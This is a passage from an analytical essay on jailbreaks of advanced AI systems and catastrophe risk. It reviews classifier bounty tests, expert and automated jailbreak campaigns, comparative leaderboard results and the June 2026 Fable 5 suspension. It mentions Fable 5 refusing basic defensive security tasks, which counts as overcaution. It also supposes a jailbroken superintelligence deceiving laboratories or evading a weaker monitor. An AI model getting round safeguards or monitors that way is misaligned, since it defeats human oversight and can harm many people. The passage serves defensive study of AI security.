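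*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used a randomised trial to test how much of an obstacle the physical work is. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience. They were given access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were taught only safety and the general use of AI models, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

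Half of the participants could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. This makes the trial more relevant to jailbreaks than most studies of AI's usefulness, because the second group was in much the same position as someone who had bypassed the classifiers.

Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) and five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group managed to do, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated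 that AI help multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

During the trial, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, which novices would struggle to notice.

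Of the 153 participants, 144 failed to complete the core tasks, even though somebody else had set up the laboratory and bought the supplies. This is good evidence that the second stage was a serious obstacle for novices in 2025, but weaker evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

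We can infer very little about a superintelligence from the trial. The models made elementary mistakes that a superintelligence would not. A superintelligence might also teach far better than a chatbot that waits for questions, by watching through a camera and correcting each movement. More importantly, it would not have to rely on novices. A malicious expert could recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, and a system pursuing the goal itself could hire experts, deceive a commercial laboratory about the purpose of an order, or operate robots. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, even for near-future AI systems.

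The trial also ended long before the later stages. Participants who completed the tasks would still have had to produce something dangerous, use it successfully and overcome the response. The results are therefore more reassuring about amateurs than the success rates suggest, but they provide no evidence about how a superintelligence would do at those stages.

### Defenders with equally capable systems

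The fourth stage depends on who else has advanced AI. Boaz Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, because the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its relative rather than absolute power. His example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs and a leader Barak considers one of the most misaligned people who ever lived. It might have ruled the world with those weapons 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because many other countries are stronger.

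Barak treats computing power as a rough measure of intelligence, and divides it between attackers, defenders and people who just want to make money. AI makes both attackers and defenders more effective, and he expects the present balance to continue as long as defenders have enough of an advantage. He also thinks the effort an attack takes rises faster than the number of victims, since it is much harder to kill a thousand people at once than to kill as many in small attacks. By this reasoning, killing everyone would be extremely hard.

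Another of Barak's reasons is less convincing. He doubts that attackers usually fail for lack of intelligence, and suggests that attacks such as Pearl Harbor and 9/11 would not have happened if the attackers had been better at predicting the results, which mostly did not advance their aims. That may be true of attackers with political aims, but better predictions would not deter someone in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, whose aim is destruction.

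Barak's main argument fits jailbreaks especially well because a jailbreak normally affects only the attacker's sessions. If a developer runs a million copies of a superintelligence and attackers jailbreak a thousand of them, the other 999,000 are equally capable and could help the defenders look for signs of the attack, repair the software it relies on or design treatments.

But most of those copies will be busy with other work, such as writing code and answering emails. Barak recommends always reserving a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power for safety, which would help keep some copies available for defense. The copies also share the weakness that the attackers exploited, so a universal jailbreak might turn the defenders' own copies against them. Unlike the attackers, the defenders also have to obey the law and get permission to act on other people's computers.

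### A first mover with no equal

Barak concedes that if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity, "we'd be doomed". His argument therefore depends on the first superintelligence not being the only one for long, or at least not being hostile while it is.

An ordinary jailbreaker can rarely take advantage of such a lead. Outsiders can usually attack a system only after its release, when the developer and other customers can use it too. The developer can help defenders further by giving them early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. A thief who steals the system before its release, or an employee who misuses it, is much more dangerous in this respect. So is a system that acts on harmful aims of its own.

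Even after a release, defenders with an equally capable system would need time to put its solutions into practice. A superintelligence might find every flaw in a hospital's software in an afternoon, but the hospital would still have to install the repairs, and a new vaccine is useless until factories have made it and nurses have given it to people. On the day of the release, the attackers could use a superintelligence against physical defences that people had built without one. This delay matters less if the attack also needs slow physical work, because the same bottlenecks would then slow the attackers too.

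### Fields where attack is cheaper than defence

Defenders with equal or even superior intelligence may still lose in a field that favours attackers. Nielsen observes that attack and defence need not be equally difficult. Suppose that the defenders have 100 times as much computing power as the attackers, and that protecting a field takes ten times as much computing power as attacking it. The defenders win easily if there is only one field to protect. But if there are 20, and they divide their effort equally while the attackers concentrate on one, they have only five times the attackers' computing power in that field, and they lose. The attackers need to win in only one field if that is enough to cause a catastrophe.

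This is a very simple model, and defenders can improve their position by protecting the most dangerous fields first. But it shows that defenders need enough extra computing power to outweigh the difference in the resources that attack and defense require, wherever a defeat would be disastrous. Barak acknowledges that AI may not help both sides equally and that the safe ratio of defenders to attackers could change.

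He nevertheless rejects the vulnerable world hypothesis. As long as aligned superintelligences are more powerful than unaligned ones, he expects the aligned ones to discover any dangerous technology first, which would give people time to prepare. That time helps only if there is something useful to prepare. In Bostrom's story, Szilard discovers the easy bomb first, but this doesn't save him because he can neither keep it secret nor remove the materials from the world.

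Barak also argues that Bostrom underestimated governments, which showed in the COVID-19 pandemic that they could quickly impose harsh restrictions. But restrictions can slow an epidemic if most people obey them, while containing a recipe for ruin would require governments to stop practically everyone who wanted to use it. Bostrom thinks general protection against black balls of this kind would need real-time surveillance of the whole world, which he recognises is drastic.

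The two may disagree less than it seems. Under Bostrom's hypothesis, devastation is extremely likely *unless* civilisation leaves its semi-anarchic condition. If aligned superintelligences were constantly searching for dangerous projects and helping governments to stop them, civilisation might already have left that condition. The remaining disagreement is about whether this arrangement would be in place in time and whether people would accept it.

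The balance is also likely to differ between fields. Defenders can fix a software flaw and send the repair to millions of computers, which stops the same attack from working on them. A disease can spread from person to person without further effort by the attacker, while defenders have to reach people one by one. Arguments for a low q are therefore more convincing for cyberattacks on well-maintained systems than for biological attacks. Controls on materials and equipment matter more for biological attacks because defenders have such difficulty catching up afterwards.

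### What an extinction claim must show

Suppose an attack gets through the first four stages. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over their future with no realistic way to regain it. A catastrophe that killed billions would not necessarily lead to any of them.

Anyone who claims that AI could cause extinction has to explain why attempts to stop the process would fail, and why nobody would survive or adapt. This is hard because people live in very different places and some depend little on modern infrastructure. Anyone who claims that AI could cause irreversible collapse has to explain why survivors could never rebuild, not just show that they had failed to do so by a certain date.

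Most of the scenarios offered for a high q stop short of this. If Nielsen's recipe killed 90% of people, about 800 million would be left, roughly as many as were alive in the mid-eighteenth century. Nielsen expects many further deaths from war and the failure of infrastructure, which is plausible, but he would need a further argument to show that no one would survive. Studies of networks support the idea that failures can spread from one system to another but, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, they do not show that such failures would kill everyone or permanently prevent recovery.

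However, being spread out protects people much better from a single event than from an enemy that keeps attacking. Unlike a virus, a superintelligence that had defeated all organised resistance could look for the islands it had missed and keep interfering with the survivors' attempts to rebuild. The argument from human resilience is therefore strongest when a person uses a jailbreak to get a weapon, and weakest when the jailbreak leaves a very capable system pursuing a lethal goal by itself.

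Sienicki and Sienicki express the total risk of a permanent outcome as

P(E) = P(C)(1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Here C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused with the help of AI, E is any of the three permanent outcomes, and Q is the chance of avoiding all of them if the catastrophe happens. Preventing catastrophes lowers P(C). Preparing for recovery, for example with independent communications and backup supplies, raises Q.

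They warn against judging safety by Q alone. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe and one catastrophe in ten has a permanent outcome, so the risk of a permanent outcome is 1%. A new safety measure then prevents most of the milder catastrophes and a few of the worst, which cuts the chance of a catastrophe to 2% and the risk of a permanent outcome to 0.8%. The world is safer, but 40% of the remaining catastrophes would be permanent, up from 10%. Similarly, if a developer stops all the minor jailbreaks and some of the serious ones, q goes up even though the danger has gone down. A high q therefore doesn't prove that safeguards are failing, and the number of successful jailbreaks also matters.

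The last term in the formula covers permanent outcomes without a catastrophe. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they could no longer regain control of them, and a jailbroken superintelligence might encourage this on behalf of its user. It would not need a weapon or a laboratory, and there might be no attack for the defenders' systems to detect.

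## Controlled tests of safeguards

Researchers can learn something about p, the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, by paying people to attack a system or writing programs that do so, and recording how much work a jailbreak takes. The results depend heavily on who attacks, how long they have and what counts as success. Nobody can safely measure q, the chance that a successful jailbreak ends in catastrophe.

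### Bounties for breaking a classifier

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype that Anthropic had built around its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One classifier checked requests and another checked answers. They invited 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To earn the full amount, a participant had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half as much detail as a model without safeguards would give.

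The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on this, and none of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine reports contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report had more than five, and the most successful participant had only six across all of their reports.

One report at first appeared to contain answers to every question. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a bug in the surrounding software, which kept sending a little text after the classifier had flagged an answer, and they did not count it as a classifier failure. That is fair in a study of classifiers, but an attacker would not care which part had failed. The p in the single-failure argument therefore applies to the whole deployed system, including its bugs.

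The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted as success, because a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would still show a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues required a universal one because making a weapon takes many steps, and an amateur needs reliable help with nearly all of them. In their simple model, an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step has only a 0.6% chance of getting detailed answers to all ten. But the steps in the model are independent and equally hard, and someone who lacks two answers out of ten may find them in a library. Willison's objection is correct where a single answer is enough to do serious harm.

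Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, describes a week that February when the public could try to jailbreak a guarded model. This time there were eight questions, all about chemical weapons, and the 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on them. Nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a nearly universal one.

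The demonstration was easier for attackers than real life in two ways. An automated grader told them whether each answer was good enough, whereas a criminal might have to try a recipe to find out whether it worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could have investigated suspicious users and patched the weaknesses they found. Even so, the classifiers would have had a perfect result if the test had ended on the fifth day.

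Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested Anthropic's next designs. One classifier now checks each answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless without it. In the final version, a "probe" first checks the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses what the model has already computed. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the decision on that traffic then depends on both.

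The table shows the results for four versions. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak got it to answer all eight.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
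| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the last version as the most robust they tested. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, and the one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. But it also faced the fewest attempts, 198,000. The previous generation had four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, we would expect about 1.1 in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a one-in-three chance of none. The results are consistent with a real improvement in robustness but don't establish it, while the fall in cost is much clearer.

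Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much a jailbreak damages the model's abilities. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions. Under two attacks of the kind that had evaded the older classifiers, it scored 49% and 32.3%. The questions are multiple choice with four options, so 32.3% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. If jailbreaks always did this kind of damage, someone who jailbroke a superintelligence might get a much less capable system, and q would be lower than it looks. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that the difference between the two scores suggests attackers could find methods that do less damage.

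### What the protection costs

The prototype that survived 3,000 hours of attack would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot, which is too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a more practical version that concentrated on chemical weapons. It added 0.38 percentage points to the share of conversations refused and 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and it cut the success rate of a large, fixed set of computer-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. However, nobody in that part of the study tried to devise new attacks against this version.

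By January 2026, the safeguards' drawbacks had become small enough that they are hard to object to. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final version alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without letting it block queries, and found that it would have refused one in 2,000 (0.05%). They compare this with a refusal rate of 0.38% a year earlier, but the two figures come from different measurements. In their own comparison, the previous generation refused 0.073%, so most of the improvement over that generation is a reduction in computation.

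These are averages over all users, and the inconvenience falls mostly on people who work near the forbidden subject. Sharma and colleagues found that extra refusals were more noticeable for chemistry questions. Cybersecurity is harder still, because defenders ask for many of the same things as attackers. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's system card (the developer's report on its safety tests), that the rate at which safety classifiers interrupted work on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5%, with little change in measured robustness. OpenAI has instead released a separate model for cybersecurity professionals, which Help Net Security describes in *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026).

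A company could probably reduce p a good deal by making its AI refuse more requests, but whether it does depends on how many customers it would lose to a rival whose AI refused fewer.

### Hours of expert work

A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak sets only a lower limit on the effort needed to find one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from many companies, has its experts keep trying until they find one and reports how long they took. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that they had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested, and that the jailbroken systems answered nearly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

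The time needed to jailbreak some systems had risen sharply. The institute measured how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. The expert needed 10 minutes for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one, about 40 times as long. The institute credits extra layers of protection, including Anthropic's classifiers, and faster repair of known weaknesses. It expects a novice would take far longer.

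Two models are not enough to establish a trend, and the institute warns that progress looks rapid or very slow depending on the systems and subjects measured. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up still worked on some recent models, and open-weight models were jailbroken quickly. The same model could be much harder to jailbreak for biology than for other subjects, partly because a strict filter on harmful biology would disrupt fewer legitimate uses.

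The ten-minute attack also involved finding and applying a publicly known weakness, while the seven-hour attack required inventing a new one. If the first attacker publishes the new method, everyone else can break the model in minutes until the developer fixes the weakness. The seven-hour figure is therefore a good measure of how hard it is to break a well-guarded model in secret, but a weaker measure of the danger once a method is circulating.

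Later results, mostly about cyberattacks, are less encouraging. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test, including multi-step tasks that the model carried out by itself. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

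The system card for the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time, or about 80 years on a single processor. According to the security site Penligent, the card also reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. The jailbroken model seemed to keep its full ability on public tests of hacking skill, unlike Claude in the science test. OpenAI says it fixed the jailbreaks the institute found, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

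A seven-hour delay would add little by itself to a safety case like that of Clymer and colleagues, which also counts the time attackers lose to bans. The institute's figures cover only the search for a jailbreak. The total effort is higher than they suggest if the developer is good at catching attackers, and lower for anyone who can buy a finished jailbreak.

### The same attacks on four companies' models

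Each company chooses its own test questions and definition of success, which makes the companies' results hard to compare. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, ran the same attacks on models from four companies. They work at or with FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation. They collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million attacks. For each model they tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together. The test requests covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field.

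| Model (developer) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 by experts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The tests took place in July 2026. More than three quarters of the experts' combinations worked on Grok 4.5, though the experts had not tailored them to it. Timm and colleagues think developers could close these gaps with publicly described defences that competitors already use. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology". That seems right about the gap between the four companies, but it doesn't mean the two strongest models are secure, and FAR.AI says they may not be.

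The dollar figures are what someone would pay to find a jailbreak if they already had FAR.AI's toolkit and used it at random. The $14,000 figure is a lower limit that depends on how much testing FAR.AI did, so a bigger test could raise it even if the models stayed the same.

FAR.AI argues more broadly that the least protected model sets the level of protection for everyone. A terrorist who gets a refusal from Claude can try Grok. On this view, Anthropic's years of work on classifiers do little to stop a determined person if another company's model will answer for $58. The organisation has also tested models beyond these four. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked the built-in safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and called the results "stark".

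However, the weakest model matters only if it is capable enough to help an attacker. A chatbot from 2023 will answer almost any question, but it adds little to what a search engine offers. If one company had the only superintelligence, an attacker who wanted its help would have to get past that company's safeguards, and other companies' safeguards would be irrelevant. The weakest-model argument would apply fully only once several companies had systems that could each cause a catastrophe. The UK institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems cannot prevent misuse forever, because the cost of building a system with any given ability keeps falling, but that they can give defenders time to prepare. The institute put the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months, which is a short time for any preparation that involves factories or hospitals.

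### What a clean result proves

Suppose 300 teams each spend a fixed time attacking a system, and none finds a universal jailbreak. If each team had an independent 1% chance of success, all 300 would fail only about 4.9% of the time (0.99^300). We can therefore be 95% confident that a team's chance of success is below about 1%. As with trials of a layered defence, doubling the number of teams would roughly halve this limit, provided they all failed.

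This guarantee weakens as the number of attackers grows. If 1,000 similar teams attacked the system after its release, and each actually had a 1% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. To be confident that 1,000 attackers had less than a 1% chance of success between them, testers would need around 300,000 campaigns without a successful attack.

Anthropic's public demonstration shows how easily a vulnerable system can pass a test. One of 339 entrants found a universal jailbreak. If 300 people with the same chance of success had taken part instead, the chance that none of them would find one was 41%. FAR.AI's figures have the same limitation. Even after 1,000 random combinations fail, 0.3% of all combinations could still work, which would be 300,000 jailbreaks out of 100 million combinations.

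The calculation also requires the campaigns to be independent. Participants in bounty programmes read the same forums and try the same well-known methods, so 300 of them may explore little more than 30 would. If a company recruits only testers who know what its engineers know, a long run of failed attacks mainly confirms that the engineers blocked the methods they already knew about.

Above all, the test campaigns have to be comparable with later attacks, and several of the clean results did not hold for a different kind of attacker. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on Anthropic's two-stage classifier without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert testers outside the programme then found some, with considerable effort and automated tools. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, although the UK institute had found them in both. OpenAI had fixed the known ones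 by then, so the results don't strictly conflict, but FAR.AI had deliberately left out "dynamic" attacks, which adapt to what the model does.

Adaptive attacks seem to matter most for well-defended models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most of the attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, but attacks that adapted to the model's answers did better. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A company that had tested its safeguards only against human attackers would have learned little about how well they would withstand such a method.

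A superintelligence would be a more extreme case of a new attacker. If one AI system tried to get past the safeguards on another, or somebody used a jailbroken copy to search for further jailbreaks, we could not estimate the odds of success from failed human campaigns, however many there were. Tests in which nobody finds a jailbreak are good evidence that ordinary people will find it difficult, which is useful because most attackers are ordinary people.

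### Whether greater capability brings robustness

All of these tests used systems well short of superintelligence. Their results would be more reassuring if systems became harder to fool as they became more capable. This is plausible, because a more capable system should be better at recognising what a request is really for, just as a person who understands a subject well is harder to trick about it.

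The game of Go provides the best-known evidence against this. Programs were already far stronger than any human player when Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues published *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* in 2022. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest. In the final version of the study, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level. The attacking program was otherwise so weak at Go that amateurs could beat it. It won by leading KataGo into a kind of position that KataGo consistently misjudged. Human players who learned the method could beat top programs without a computer's help.

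In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried to repair the weakness. They trained KataGo on positions that exposed it, put the program through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and tried a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none stopped newly trained attackers, most of which exploited variations on the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues had expected Go to be a favourable case for defenders, since the rules never change and the programs learn by playing against an opponent.

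These studies show that a system with extraordinary average ability can still have a gross blind spot, and that patching examples of the blind spot may not remove it. Superhuman ability therefore does not guarantee robustness. The studies are less informative about how common such blind spots would be in a superintelligence. KataGo can only play Go, so it cannot notice that an opponent is behaving oddly and ask someone about it. The attackers could also query its network as often as they liked while training their attack, with no monitor to ban them.

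Language models can at least reason about what a user is trying to do, and this has made some people more hopeful about defences. Gleave now heads FAR.AI and co-wrote its leaderboard. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview with him, introduces him as having been "fairly bearish" about defences until recently, and points to the rise of reasoning in AI models as a reason for more hope. Written reasoning gives a model a chance to reconsider a suspicious request before it answers. A monitor can also check the reasoning for as long as it stays readable, and Timm and colleagues recommend that developers monitor it.

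There is better evidence that capability helps the guard. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and adjusted them to raise the same number of false alarms, and the larger ones caught more jailbreaks. The probe in the later system also supports this. It caught nearly as many harmful exchanges as a separate classifier that took far more compute to run, so the protected model's internal activity evidently contained much of the information needed to recognise such exchanges.

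The record for whole systems is poorer. The UK institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks people had devised in a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). FAR.AI also found no consistent improvement from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5. The experts' combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four fields, and random search found more universal jailbreaks in it overall.

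The institute concludes that robustness depends mainly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. This fits FAR.AI's results, in which the models whose developers had invested longest in layered safeguards did best. The weak correlation between capability and robustness across companies shows that neglect can easily cancel out any help capability gives. It does not show that capability is useless, because companies differ in many other ways.

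Greater capability can even create new openings for attackers. The institute points out that an attacker may be able to communicate with a very capable model in a way that a weaker monitor cannot follow. Any language or code that the model has learned and the monitor has not is a possible way past the monitor. A developer who saved money by guarding a superintelligence with a much smaller classifier would be exposed to such attacks. A probe is less exposed because it reads the activity of the large model itself, which may reveal what the model has understood, however the attacker phrased it.

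## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Claude Fable 5 is probably the best-documented example so far of how a company and a government react when somebody jailbreaks a system after its release, which controlled tests don't show. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later, after Amazon researchers reported a way past its safeguards.

### Testing before the launch

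Anthropic had reason to be careful with Fable 5 because it considers Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also made the safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, much larger than at any earlier launch.

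Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The blocks particularly affected security workers, who joked on launch day about the basic defensive tasks the model would not do.

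Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports thousands of hours of red-teaming by the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff, none of whom had found a universal jailbreak. More than 1,000 of those hours came from a bug bounty for outsiders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

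*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the system card as reporting that the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days. This need not contradict Anthropic's claim, because a jailbreak can work on long tasks without covering many kinds of harm. But it suggests that the total number of hours is a poor guide to how long the best attackers would need.

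The testers were also looking mainly for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic had said at launch that narrower ones probably existed, so finding one within three days did not contradict the testers' results.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, told the company about the findings.

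*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that news of the jailbreak reached the government on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call scheduled about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so that day, adding that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading company's models. The disclosure may have been less accidental than this account suggests, because Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

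The next day, the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. The two sides disagree about how much warning the company had. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the demand came without notice and with a 90-minute deadline. Administration officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company to act voluntarily.

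At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without government approval. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by ten o'clock it had switched both models off for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

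### The government's concern

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger. The fullest public explanation came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, and Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises it. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the guardrails or take the model down because he did not consider the jailbreak serious. Sacks found it hard to see how a jailbreak that lets people operate a cyberweapon could not be serious, and pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

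A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by IAPP.

This view has some merit. Anthropic had said publicly that the model underlying Fable 5 was too dangerous for general release. When officials heard of a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, they had to consider that it might expose much more than Amazon had found, and they could not know on the first day whether it did. The Decoder notes that Amodei said in 2023 that "a jailbreak could be life or death", though he was talking about future models with dangerous scientific knowledge.

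But the jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic later told the government it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China.

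Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a further suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear how the White House had learned of this. Anthropic said officials had never raised it when they discussed the jailbreak. The company was also suing the Pentagon in a separate dispute over military uses of its models. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports some controls on AI exports, questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the order. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the earlier disputes.

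With so many possible motives, the order itself is weak evidence about how dangerous the jailbreak was.

### What the jailbreak gave an attacker

Anthropic answered the government by running the same tasks on other models. Many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the jailbreak had unblocked only routine defensive work and exposed none of the abilities that make Mythos special.

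Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, so an outside reading is valuable. Katie Moussouris founded Luta Security, created the Pentagon's first bug bounty programme and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Anthropic privately sent her the research paper and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she seems to be the only outside expert who has read the paper.

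By Moussouris's account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review, but the researchers still obtained repaired code and, after several manual steps, scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day.

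Her "scripts that test the repairs" and Anthropic's "demonstration of an exploit" may well describe the same thing, because a common way to check that a flaw is gone is to try to trigger it. Such findings are hard to grade because a defender can see a safety check in the same code that an official sees as a weapon.

Two details count slightly against Anthropic. Its statement on the day of the order described the vulnerabilities as "previously known" and minor, but the planted flaws could not have been in Fable 5's training data, so the model must have found them by analysing the code. The list of blocked tasks that Anthropic published in July also includes exploit development among the high-risk work that Fable 5's classifiers should always stop. The list's exception for things that other models can already do covers only finding vulnerabilities. By Anthropic's own list, then, the one demonstration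 looks like a small failure of the main safeguard, even if it was harmless.

Other security experts mostly sided with Anthropic. More than 100 security experts and other technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their view that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own claim that Mythos 5 is better than any other model. But Fable 5's defenders only had to show that attackers could get the same results as Amazon by using other models, and Anthropic's tests are fairly good evidence that they could.

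### A dispute about grading

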